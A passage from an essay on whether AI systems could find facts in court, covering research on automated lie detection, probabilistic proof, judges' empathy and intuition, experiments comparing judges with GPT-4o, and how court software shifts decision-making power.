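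Programs do better on average. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 3,653 programs from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. To build such a program, researchers collect statements they have reason to think are true or false, convert the text into numbers, train the program on some of them and test whether it can sort the others. Loconte and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because very different methods, including some that rely on people, reach about the same accuracy. Large language models have not raised this ceiling.

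| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People listening without a special method | about 54% |
| Programs that measure a single verbal cue | 55.2% |
| People scoring transcripts by their content | 70% |
| Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder | 71% |
| Trained programs, on average | 74.4% |

The figures come from different studies with different statements, so a gap of a few points means little. They do show that people who use a method perform nearly as well as the programs, so comparing programs with unaided listeners overstates the programs' advantage.

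A result from a program with 74.4% accuracy is also weak evidence by the standards of a trial. If the program mistakes lies for truth as often as it mistakes truth for lies, it is about 2.9 times (0.744 ÷ 0.256) as likely to label Clara "truthful" when she is telling the truth as when she is lying. That label would move a judge who thought there was a 50% chance she was telling the truth to about 74%. For a listener with 54% accuracy, the ratio is about 1.2, which would move the same judge to 54%.

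The results are worse when lies are rare. If 100 of 1,000 witnesses lie, the program will flag about 74 of them, but also about 230 of the 900 honest ones. About three out of four witnesses it flags would be telling the truth. Loconte and colleagues found a similar weakness in the published results. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the programs were right 83.6% of the time on average, less often than a program that always gave the more common answer.

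The data used in lie-detection research also have problems. Only 36 of the 289 research reports used statements that the researchers could fully check, for instance by asking people to describe a video or carry out a mock crime. Over 40% used fake reviews, and most studied people who made up a whole story, whereas real liars often slip a lie into an account that is mostly true. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that reached nearly 80% accuracy on real trials, compared with slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. But with trial transcripts, researchers may have to infer who lied from the judge's decision. A program trained that way learns to identify the witnesses judges disbelieved, even if some of them were honest.

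Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar material, from about 81% on the kind of data the programs were trained on to 76% on a separate dataset, after adjusting for other differences. Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, tested models on seven collections of statements, two of them legal, and found that the results depended strongly on the subject. Specially trained models did best where there was plenty of data, but on the small legal collections, large language models given only a few examples could do about as well. Asking a model to reason step by step often gave worse results than asking for the answer directly.

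Language models without special training have been poor at detecting lies, and they do not consistently err in the same direction. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose best accuracy was 57.7%. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying*, a university summary of the research, describes the AI as far less accurate than people and often inclined to judge statements to be lies. The best score is close to the usual human figure, so the shortfall must come from the other tests. Markowitz and Hancock, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had found the opposite tendency. Their models judged between 67% and 99% of statements to be true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, but a court could not assume that the next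 one would err in the same direction.

Clara may have lied, but she may also have misheard. A judge can check her account against the restaurant bill and the other evidence, and so can a language model that has the bill. Seeing witnesses in person therefore gives judges less of an advantage than lawyers tend to assume. The remaining advantage comes mostly from being able to question them.

### Proof by numbers alone

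A machine could have all the available evidence, calculate correctly and still reach a verdict that most people find unjust. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this problem in 1977 with an imaginary rodeo. Of its 1,000 spectators, 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can tell who paid. They pick one spectator and sue him for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, so he should lose under the civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. On the same evidence, the organisers could sue every other spectator and collect from all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

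One explanation is that the count would be the same whether or not this man paid, so it is not evidence about him in particular. It sets a starting probability, and no other evidence in the case changes it. A witness who says she saw him climb the fence is different, because she would probably not have said so if he had paid. Genetic evidence in a paternity case is also statistical, but the test would very likely have given a different result if the man were not the father. The objection is therefore to numbers that do not depend on what the person did.

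Cohen's 50.1% can be worked out without a computer, so the case counts against any finding, by a person or a machine, that rests only on someone's membership of a group. Some court software produces evidence of this kind. A forecast that people in Anna's position win 70% of the time describes other people's cases, and it would be 70% whether or not Ben promised. A program that weighs Ben's message is less open to this objection, because what he wrote depends on what he had agreed. With a language model, it can be hard to tell which kind of evidence led to the finding. The finding may quote the message but rest mostly on the pattern in past cases.

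Cohen also raised the problem of conjunction, which arises when a claim has several parts. Suppose an injured woman has to prove that a driver was careless and that the crash, rather than an old injury, caused her back pain. The judge thinks each is 70% likely, and the two are independent. There are four possibilities:

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The driver was careless and the crash caused the pain | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
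| The driver was careless but the crash did not cause the pain | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| The driver was careful but the crash caused the pain | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The woman wins if the judge applies the civil standard to each part of her account, but loses if the judge applies it to the whole, which is slightly more likely to be false than true. Applying it to the whole would also make claims with many parts very hard to prove, since each of five independent parts would need a probability of about 87%. Some scholars avoid the choice by comparing complete accounts. She wins on that approach because her account is more than twice as likely as any single rival.

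The problem is milder when the parts support each other. If the crash is 90% likely to have caused the pain given that the driver was careless, the whole account is 63% likely.

This too is a problem for human judges, who usually consider each part in turn and never multiply the probabilities. A program that combines probabilities needs an explicit rule. Whoever writes the program has to choose one rule for all cases, and that choice can decide who wins.

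### Reasons, beliefs and responsibility

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) gives an argument that does not depend on machines making mistakes. It imagines two creatures that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. A Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" does it from patterns in existing texts. Both rule that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe the particles that would have made the court's printer produce this judgment, and the monster can only describe patterns of words. Neither can tell Tom why he *ought* to pay, which is what he wanted to know.

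Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not require a judge's reasons to be good, but they must at least be an attempt to justify the ruling. A judge who explained her ruling by saying that she had missed lunch would fail this test, and so would any AI that works from statistical correlations, however accurate it became.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that correlation is enough for some jobs. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist relies on correlations too. Whether Ben promised to repay is closer to the economist's question than to Tom's, since it concerns what happened, and a correlation can be a good reason to believe that something happened. The argument is therefore weaker against a machine that finds facts than against one that applies the law. It still has some force, because finding facts in court also involves choices that need justifying, such as whether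 the evidence is enough and whether to disregard a confession that the police obtained by threats.

One could object that current models give reasons whenever a user asks. On Ebrahimi Afrouzi's account, this would change little because the model would still have produced those reasons from correlations. But judges also sometimes form a view first and write the reasons later, and the losing party can only assess the written reasons.

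Other legal scholars argue that machines lack the understanding that fact-finding requires. Taking evidence means talking with witnesses and adjusting to their answers, and assessing it means comparing what they said with experience of how people live. On this view, a program can label a frightened face but doesn't know what fear is like. What that experience adds to judging is a question about empathy. The argument doesn't establish that judges are more accurate, because nobody can reliably check what a witness felt, and so nobody can show that a judge's reading is better than a machine's. Language models can already hold conversations and adjust their questions, so the argument has to rest on what understanding is, not on how well a machine performs.

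栗 borrows a similar view of meaning from the philosopher John Searle, who held that a program handles symbols only by their form, while a mind also attaches content to them. That view is hard to reconcile with 栗's expectation that engineers will overcome the obstacles one by one. If Searle is right, a better program would not help, because it would still handle symbols only by their form.

栗 sets a 90% threshold for belief and also considers a test from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. People often feel nothing in particular about their firmest beliefs, so Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far someone would act on it, as in a bet. A machine could train by betting on everyday situations and adjusting when it lost. 栗 sees two difficulties. The machine would not suffer from losing, so the stakes would not be real. Its beliefs would also depend on which situations the trainers had chosen,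 so each machine would end up with its own outlook, as people do, and lose the objectivity that made it attractive to courts.

A program cannot take responsibility for a finding of fact. A judge signs the finding, has to answer for it and may face discipline for misconduct, but nobody can discipline a program. This doesn't affect whether a program can find facts correctly, but it is a reason to have a person answer for the finding even if the program is more accurate.

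### Judges make mistakes too

Supporters of machine fact-finding reply that the people in a case care most about whether the finding is right. If a machine convicted fewer innocent people, they argue, its lack of beliefs would be a minor drawback. Andy Hessick, the law school's interim dean, introduced the North Carolina mock trial in this spirit. "Jurors are imperfect. They have biases. They use mental shortcuts," he said, as quoted in UNC-Chapel Hill's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025). The jury that convicted Sally Clark believed a probability reached by faulty multiplication, and most people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Wu cites research in which about 80% of jurors had made up their minds after the opening remarks, and other studies in which jurors were more lenient towards defendants like themselves.

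Machines can avoid some of these influences. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a more sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. However, the experiment concerned the application of law. In Wu's simulated juries, models reproduced human bias and were generally harsher towards defendants from a different background than the juror they were playing. Wu had told the models which backgrounds and political views to play, so a court that left out the role-play might see less of this bias.

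The effects of the defendant's own statement are harder to attribute to the role-play. Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15 and compared the scores with and without the statement. Most decisions did not change, but the average verdict became harsher with 15 of the 20 models and milder with the other five. The shifts were small, with Gemini 3 Flash about 0.55 points milder and Qwen3 about 0.59 points harsher, but a defendant's decision to speak could still help or hurt depending on which model the court used.

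Deciding whether judges or machines make more mistakes requires knowing what really happened, and in most trials nobody does. The UNC School of Law reports that all three chatbots in the North Carolina simulation voted to acquit, while in the real case the judge convicted the student and an appeal court upheld the conviction. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the simulation, had defended the real student. None of this establishes whether the student committed the robbery. A machine that agreed with judges more often would not necessarily be more accurate.

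A fairer comparison would give judges and machines the same evidence, from real witnesses to events that researchers had staged. Even if the machines made fewer mistakes, the pattern of those mistakes would matter, because a hundred courts using the same model might all misread Ben's message in the same way, which a hundred judges would not do.

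## What do empathy, a sense of justice and intuition add to a judgment?

A hundred judges would read Ben's message in different ways, partly because they have lived different lives. People who want humans to stay in charge of fact-finding usually see this as a strength and attribute it to empathy, a sense of justice and intuition. Empathy lets the judge see that a man who owes a friend money might write something as vague as "I'll sort it out" because he is embarrassed. Intuition gives her the impression that Ben is dodging a question before she can say which answer made her think so. Her sense of justice is the conviction, felt before or apart from the formal reasons, that an outcome is right or wrong. It may trouble her at the end, when the evidence favours Anna but ruling for Anna still feels wrong.

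All three can also mislead her. She may pity Ben, dislike his manner or too readily believe people who remind her of herself.

### Sharing a feeling and understanding a situation

For *Unveiling Polish judges' views on empathy and impartiality*, Stępień (2024) interviewed 37 Polish judges, nearly all from the courts that hear ordinary cases first, for about 100 minutes each. Some took empathy to mean seeing a situation through another person's eyes. Others used *współodczuwanie* (feeling something together with someone). Another common term, *wczucie się* (feeling one's way into another person's position), has some of both meanings.

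A judge can understand that Ben was ashamed of his debts without feeling ashamed herself. Sharing someone's feelings is quick and hard to control, and we tend to do it more for people who resemble us or are in the room. If Ben weeps in the witness box and Anna has sent only her lawyer, the judge will share more of Ben's feelings, although his tears are not evidence of what he promised. Understanding someone's feelings takes effort, but the judge can make that effort for Anna as well as for Ben.

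None of the judges thought that empathy conflicts with impartiality, and Stępień identifies five ways in which they reconciled the two. The most common was to use empathy in the hearing, where they said it helps a judge question people, but to decide the case on the evidence and the law. Some claimed to give both sides equal empathy, which one colleague doubted, asking how a judge could empathise with a company. Others defined empathy as understanding without shared feeling, including a family judge whose definition had covered both until the conversation turned to impartiality. Others monitored themselves, and one described "alert lamps" that come on when a litigant's life resembles her own. Two argued that strict impartiality can be unfair when one party plainly cannot cope with the case.

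The most common answer, that empathy stays out of the verdict, works less well for facts than for law. Whether the judge finds that Ben promised depends on what the witnesses tell her, and that depends on what she asks them. If empathy leads her to ask Ben gently about his debts, and he admits that he had begged Anna for help with the rent, then empathy has influenced the finding, even though there was nothing wrong with the question.

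These are judges' descriptions of themselves. The volunteers may have been unusually interested in empathy, and the Polish government was attacking the courts at the time, so they had a reason to present their profession as humane. Stępień also found that most of them talked much more about looking impartial, for instance by keeping a stone face, than about checking their own reactions, although hiding sympathy does not reduce its influence.

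### The judge's hunch

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, gave the classic account of judicial intuition in a 1929 article, *The Judgment Intuitive*. He described studying all the material in a case, thinking it over and then waiting for a feeling, the "hunch", that connected the question with its answer. Only afterwards did he look for rules and reasons, partly to convince himself and partly to satisfy critics. On this account, the reasoning in a published opinion defends the decision rather than describing how the judge reached it. Such a hunch is more than a guess, because it follows long study by an experienced judge.

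Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, observed something similar in Italy. Researchers on their project followed 80 criminal cases, watching 158 hearings and 47 deliberations. In one case, the police had caught six people taking mimosa from a private garden on Women's Day. Judge Ines (a pseudonym) read in the police report that officers had watched the thieves and that the tree had broken branches, and remarked that there was really nothing to do. Then she read the defence brief, which argued that the six had never taken possession of the flowers, and found a ruling by Italy's highest criminal court that treated a similar case as only attempted theft. She kept looking and noticed that there were already branches in the car when the police arrived, which for her made it a completed theft.

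Contini and colleagues attribute the extra work to doubt, which they count as an emotion. Ines felt certain but used doubt to resist that feeling. Hutcheson searched for reasons to support his hunch, whereas Ines went to the place most likely to prove hers wrong.

Jerome Frank, an American lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, doubted whether judges could reach the facts this way. He summed up the usual view of judging as "rules times facts equals the decision", and objected that the facts in this formula are only what the judge believes about the events. Witnesses misperceive, forget and lie, and the judge who listens to them is herself a kind of witness, with the same faults. A cough or an accent may remind her of someone she disliked without her noticing. "Are judges human?" Frank asked in 1931. Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* contrasts his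 question with the nineteenth-century assumption that well-trained judges, given the same facts and laws, would always reach the same verdict.

Ines could test her hunch because it was about things other people could check, such as when the police arrived. If the judge in Anna's case has a hunch that Ben is lying, there may be nothing in the file to test it against, and people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Practice may not help much, because a judge rarely finds out whether a witness lied, whereas a chess player can learn from a bad hunch by losing the game. The hunch is still a good reason to ask Ben another question or to compare his account with the restaurant bill.

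### An alarm that something is wrong

People usually experience their sense of justice as unease about a result. In Cohen's rodeo example, most people feel that a verdict against the spectator would be wrong before they can explain why. This unease does not explain what is wrong with the verdict, but it gives them a reason to look for an explanation.

Suppose the evidence puts the probability that Ben promised at 0.92 and the judge's threshold is 0.9, but the judge is still uneasy about ruling for Anna. Her unease may come from the facts, because she realises that Anna never mentioned a loan until she fell out with Ben, and that nobody asked Anna why. It may come from the rule, if Ben would lose his home by having to repay immediately. Or she may feel sorry for him. She has to work out which it is, because only the gap in the facts is a reason to reopen the evidence.

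Judges often describe strong feelings about a case and then set them aside. One Polish judge told Stępień about cases where "my heart is broken" but the ruling had to go against the person, and called this a boxing match with oneself. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) quotes an appeal judge in Ohio who expressed deep sadness at a death and added that his feelings must not influence his review of the law.

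A program can produce a rough equivalent by comparing its result with those of similar cases and flagging it if it departs from the usual pattern. This check would miss a case in which the usual pattern is itself unjust.

### How three judges weighed a woman's account

In another of the Italian cases, three judges had to decide whether a man had abused his partner and committed sexual violence against her. The most serious incident involved only the two of them. Italian courts can convict of such crimes on the victim's word if they find it credible, so the case depended on whether the judges believed her.

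She had testified that he attacked her and got her back into his car by taking her handbag from a witness's car. The judges asked themselves why he would do that. They decided that he had not wanted to steal the bag, but had not come to terms with the separation and was trying, in his own way, to recover his position. One judge raised the only point against her, that she had not reported the incident immediately, and another replied that she had told the full story once she was calmer. They also noted that her testimony was short and precise and that she had not exaggerated.

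Almost none of this appeared in the written judgment. The judges called her account consistent and free of rancour, and listed the evidence that confirmed it: three witnesses, emails, a medical certificate and a police record. They left out their theory about the handbag and the separation.

Contini and colleagues call this part of the discussion a "reality check", a test of whether the legal version of events could really have happened between these two people. They consider the judges' empathy crucial to this test, although legal method has no place for empathy. Their observations show how the judges reached their view, but not whether it was right. The handbag theory is a story in Pennington and Hastie's sense, and a coherent story may be false. One judge also contrasted the incident with a man taking a woman into a forest and holding her there for an hour. That comparison was risky, since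 a judge who treated the forest case as the standard might have doubted this woman because her experience was different.

The researchers also argue that predictive software and language models leave out what the judges needed. They did not test any such system, so this argument rests on their account of how the systems work. Their best evidence is the gap between the discussion and the judgment, because software trained on published judgments learns from texts in which judges have already left out the empathy. Eric Posner made a related point in an April 2026 lecture, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, describing AI as trained on the "official story" of law. But language models have also learned from novels, letters and many accounts of separations. Given the full testimony, a current model could probably suggest why the man took the bag, though it would still depend on someone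 having written down what the judges saw and heard.

### Seeing the person in court

Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, makes a more general argument about what happens when a judge faces a person, starting from an everyday ability she calls moral perception. People usually see each other at once as beings with minds and with lives that matter, as when a parent feels a child shivering and reaches for a blanket. But they do not see everyone equally well. Many non-autistic people, for example, have misread autistic people's gestures and expressions as meaningless or as symptoms. Following the philosopher Iris Murdoch, van Grunsven thinks people can improve their moral perception with effort, and that the effort never ends.

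She then argues that modern law is meant to bring about this kind of progress. It grew partly out of the rejection of state torture, some of its statutes protect people who had been overlooked, and its trials bring a judge face to face with a particular person. She thinks AI threatens all this because it relies on what can be counted and perpetuates past decisions. As software takes over more of the process, judges meet fewer people, law schools have less reason to train judges' perception, and people whom society overlooks lose hope of changing the law by making themselves seen.

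The argument depends on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that Van Grunsven follows. It holds that living things perceive the world from the start in terms of what matters to them. A hungry animal, for example, sees an apple as something to eat. Nothing matters to a computer in this sense, so on her account it cannot see a defendant as a judge does. If perception only delivered neutral information and evaluation came afterwards, a computer could do the first part and a judge the second. A reader who rejects enactivism can therefore reject her conclusion about computers.

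Moral perception can affect findings of fact as well as how people are treated. If Clara were autistic and avoided eye contact, a judge who took that for evasion would wrongly discount her evidence. This example counts equally against judges, and van Grunsven accepts that. She cites research on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Employers won 92% of the court cases in the ten years after the Act. A win rate cannot by itself show that the judges were wrong, but she treats it as a sign that a law meant to make people visible can fail because of those who apply it.

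She replies that automation would not cure the problem. In 1984 the United States tried to remove bias from federal sentencing with detailed rules that left judges little discretion, and officials wrote a computer program to apply them. Critics complained that judges had become sentencing machines. The legal scholar Andrea Roth, whom van Grunsven quotes, describes human discretion as a "safety valve" for rules that catch more cases than they should. Van Grunsven also points out that a system trained on biased decisions will repeat them, while judges change their minds and younger judges replace those who retire. This argument is convincing for software that forecasts outcomes from past cases, but less so for a language model that a judge asks whether a witness's manner might have an innocent explanation. Van Grunsven herself suggests, tentatively, that AI could help judges notice such failures.

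*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, by the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, argues that whoever judges should also be liable to be judged. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale explained the reasoning in a 2019 review for the online journal *Jotwell*. In a democracy, citizens impose the rules on themselves, and the judge could have been the defendant. The judge can therefore say that she is applying constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and the convicted person can say that people like him carry out the process. Neither could say this about a machine, because it cannot go to prison or lose its savings. The two professors accept that current AI has practical faults, but they argue that human judges would still matter if engineers fixed all of them, because role reversal has value even if it does nothing for accuracy.

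An innocent defendant might disagree if a human judge convicted him when a machine would have acquitted him. He would lose his liberty for the sake of the principle, and the argument doesn't establish how many such errors the principle justifies. The judge's chance of trading places with the person she judges is also often only formal, since a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to depend on the benefits she takes away from a claimant. In Anna's case the chance is quite real, because any judge might lend money to a friend.

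### Do judges follow sympathy or precedent?

Arguments for human feeling in court assume that it changes decisions, and usually that it improves them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested the first assumption in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal, with briefs that focused on one simple legal question. Each judge received one of four versions, in which the precedent favoured one side or the other and the defendant was more or less sympathetic. The precedent was weak, and the differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant.

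The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and legal policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

The experiment was small, with 32 judges by Spamann and Klöhn's count (31 in later papers), or about 16 for each defendant. If the gap is 45 percentage points, that is about seven judges, and the margin of error for two groups of that size is up to 35 points either way. The true effect could therefore be very large or fairly modest.

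Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the judges with 91 students at elite American law schools who had decided the same case. The students followed the law and ignored sympathy. GPT-4o did the same in Posner and Saran's experiment, as the previous section explained. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited, describes how they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

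The summary concludes that this formalism, meaning strict adherence to legal rules, is "deeply embedded in its architecture". Instructions that failed to change one model's behaviour cannot show that, because the cause might equally be its training texts. In Wu's simulated juries, where models played particular people, the defendant's background and statement did affect the verdicts.

| Study | Who decided | Effect of sympathy | Effect of precedent or other law |
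|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn, 2016 | 32 US federal judges | Large | None detectable |
| Spamann and Klöhn, 2024 | 91 US law students | Little or none | Strong |
| Posner and Saran | GPT-4o | Little or none | Strong |
| Klerman and Spamann, 2022 | 61 US federal judges | None detectable | Weak at best |

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in the last row, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. Klerman and Spamann registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. With about 30 judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error is about 25 points, so the study would probably have detected an effect of 45 points but could easily have missed one of 15.

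Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, repeated the war crimes design with 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France, Germany and India. Even in this much larger group, the effect of precedent was barely detectable. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the field and called the effect of law in such experiments "puzzlingly weak". They warned that when neither factor tested explains the decisions, nobody can tell whether the unexplained part comes from law or something else. The evidence that judges pay little attention to a weak precedent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they follow sympathy.

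Wistrich and colleagues also found a sympathy effect in six experiments on real judges, using different cases. The experiments tested whether judges' feelings about the people involved would affect their rulings on matters such as illegal immigration, medical marijuana, a strip search and credit card debt. The researchers concluded that judges could not put those feelings aside. Together with the null result from the car accident, this suggests that sympathy influences judges in some cases but not others, and that a few experiments cannot predict which.

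None of these experiments tested what empathy adds to fact-finding. In the war crimes case, the judges read papers about a defendant they never met and could not question, and his appealing traits had no bearing on the legal issue. The experiment therefore measured pity or liking in a setting where understanding the defendant could add little.

### Justice in the single case, or unequal treatment?

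The judges in the war crimes experiment may have been doing their job better than the students or the machine, because experienced judges know that a rule can produce an unjust result and have learned when to bend it. Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" William Brennan, a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought a judge's passionate responses were a desirable part of judging. He credited empathy for one of his best-known opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which protected welfare recipients from losing their benefits improperly.

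The comparison with students supports this reading only if experience made the judges wiser, but experience might instead have made them more confident about indulging their sympathies. In a later test that Posner described in his lecture, judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, while the judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong and reached inconsistent results that are hard to see as wisdom.

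On the other reading, sympathy is a bias that defeats equal treatment. Most American judges say they hold this view. When Elena Kagan was asked at her confirmation hearing whether feelings may ever decide a close case, she replied that "it's law all the way down". Wistrich and colleagues think the worry behind such statements is reasonable, because judges may feel more for people who share their politics or culture, and a decision made out of pity for one litigant can become the rule for later litigants. In the experiment, two defendants had the same legal case, and the more likeable one did better.

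It is hard to know why the judges left the defendant's character out of their reasons. They may have known that it was a bad reason, or they may not have noticed its influence. But the Italian panel did not mention its empathy either, and that empathy was an honest attempt to understand what had happened. One scholar quoted by Wistrich and colleagues says that calling a judge emotional is "a stinging insult", so judges have reason to hide good uses of feeling as well as bad ones.

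The case for sympathy is weaker in findings of fact than in sentencing or remedies. When the law lets a judge choose between outcomes, a person's circumstances can be a proper reason to choose a milder one. But whether Ben promised to repay does not depend on how much he deserves help, so pity for him does not make the promise any less likely. Understanding him can change the judge's estimate in either direction, because it can help the judge work out why he wrote what he wrote.

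### What the judge can put in her reasons

A prosecutor's or judge's feeling about a case is easiest to defend when it leads them to ask questions. Stefano, a prosecutor in the Italian study, received a police report of a quarrel at night in which a man had shaken his small daughter while threatening his wife. He felt that he could not make sense of the couple from the report, and had the woman brought to see him the same afternoon. She described poverty, constant quarrels and an arrogant, violent husband, but no established pattern of violence, which Italian law requires for the crime of domestic abuse. Stefano decided that the case did not amount to that crime, but asked for a restraining order. Because the woman's answers are on record, a lawyer who suspects that he sympathised too much with the husband's money troubles can check whether they support his decision.

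Judges can state their understanding of someone's motives as an inference in their written reasons. The Italian panel could have written that the man took the handbag to make the woman return to him, and explained which evidence suggested it. His lawyer could then have challenged this inference on appeal. The judges left it out, so nobody could challenge it, although it was the most disputable part of their thinking.

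Judges also need to record what they see in a witness. When a 17-year-old struggled to testify, Judge Lina dictated into the minutes that the witness was touching her hair and neck, stopping, and reaching for her therapist's hand. Lina did this in front of everyone so the lawyers could object if they had seen something else. The appeal judges would then have an agreed description instead of having to rely on Lina's impression. The description records distress, which does not prove honesty, but both sides can argue about what it means. In his lecture, Posner gave a similar reason for leaving the closest cases to people, saying he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

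Liking or disliking a party cannot be a reason for a finding of fact, and a judge who noticed that it had influenced her would have to start again. Written reasons are a poor safeguard against this influence, because the judges in the war crimes experiment still wrote respectable ones. It may help more if the judge privately imagines Anna with Ben's manner and Ben with Anna's, and asks herself whether she would still believe the same account.

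The remaining case is unease for which the judge can find no reason. Damaška's distinction between rules that block a finding and rules that force one helps here. In a criminal trial, a judge may convict only if the evidence convinces her, so a doubt she cannot resolve despite her best efforts can block a conviction, provided she can say what the doubt is about. But a feeling of certainty cannot force a conviction when the evidence is missing. In a civil case, unease should count for less, because refusing Anna's claim on a vague doubt might cost her €3,000 that Ben really owes.

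## Who exercises judicial power when software shapes the findings, and what could justify it?

A judge who rules against Anna signs the judgment and has to explain it, and Anna can appeal. If a program sorted the file first, people Anna will never meet made some of the choices behind that judgment. They worked for a software company or a court's IT department, perhaps years before she lent Ben the money. Nobody gave them a share in the decision, but building the program forced them to settle questions that a judge would otherwise settle and explain in each case.

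### Choices that builders make

The people who build court software decide what it counts as evidence. If a program reads bank records and written messages but cannot process testimony, Clara's memory of the dinner does not affect its result. A judge who refused to hear Clara would have to give a reason, which Anna could challenge on appeal, but a builder who leaves out recordings because they are awkward to process does not have to explain that choice to anyone.

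Builders also choose which results the software treats as correct when it learns from past cases. Nobody knows for certain what happened in most of those cases, so builders use the judges' rulings. Suppose 60 earlier claimants really had been promised repayment, but judges who distrusted unwritten loans believed only 40 of them. A program that copied those rulings perfectly would also reject the other 20, and its builders could report 100% accuracy. A judge who shares her colleagues' distrust of unwritten loans can say so in her reasons, and Anna can argue that they were wrong.

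The starting value and the threshold look more technical. Ben's message was enough to prove the promise from a starting value of 0.5 but not from 0.4, so whoever picks the number can decide the case. Builders may pick a threshold without noticing. If they train a program to make as few mistakes as possible, every mistake counts as equally bad, so the program applies the civil threshold even in a criminal court.

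Finally, builders decide what the judge sees first. The same payment can look like a debt if the chronology opens with the bank transfer, or a present if it opens with Ben's birthday. A judge can reread the file in another order, but research on jurors who made up their minds after the opening remarks suggests that first impressions are hard to change.

These choices change the judge's decision space, the range of outcomes she can in practice still choose and give reasons for, but not her legal powers. If the summary omits the message about summer, she is still legally free to find that Ben promised, but she lacks the best reason for doing so.

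Power can also move within the courts. Fan Chuanming (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Observation"), describes how digital systems in Chinese courts record each step of a judge's work, so that supervisors can follow a case while it is in progress. Fan compares this to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates know that a guard may be watching at any moment. Fan accepts that this monitoring makes judges follow procedure more closely, but argues that it also pushes them towards merely formal uniformity, partly because of how courts assess their performance. If a judge knows that a supervisor will see her depart from a suggested finding, she has a reason to accept it that is unrelated to Anna and Ben's case.

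Other Chinese scholars worry more about companies. Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, an article on technology companies' part in judicial AI, argues that firms officially develop, maintain and operate the systems but in practice also process the courts' data, control procedure and take part in adjudication. Zheng attributes this to the courts' heavy caseloads and the firms' pursuit of profit. Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reports that the Supreme People's Court claims its system connects to every working judge's desk and has a role in every verdict. Chen also quotes a Chinese law professor who warns of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

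### Three ways of bringing in AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in Court*, Thomas Buocz (2018), then a law student in Vienna, calls this kind of change the hidden relinquishment of decision-making power. He worries less about a proposal to replace judges, which people could debate openly, than about a gradual change that goes undebated because nobody notices it. He imagines three roles for AI in court.

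The AI Librarian finds sources for the judge. Buocz argues that research and decision cannot be separated, because choosing and connecting the sources already shapes the result. A judge can ask a human librarian why he picked certain cases, but she cannot ask a legal database, whose owner often keeps the ranking method secret, and Buocz expects AI to be even harder to question. In his example, a judge asks for the most relevant sources in the order in which they will appear in her judgment. The program can only order them by anticipating the judgment, so the list leads her to a result the program has already reached. Similarly, to list the messages between Anna and Ben in the order the judge will need them, a program has to settle on an account of what happened.

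The AI Advocate General is named after the advocates general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, who publicly propose a solution before the judges decide. The AI's proposal is also public, and the judge can adopt or reject it. Buocz still expects judges to follow it more and more. He predicts that higher courts will overturn decisions less often when a large share of the text is machine-written, and that judges who know this will find it difficult to justify departing from the proposal. In the end, they might only deliver the machine's decisions. He has no data for this prediction, but it is a reason to study how judges respond to machine advice.

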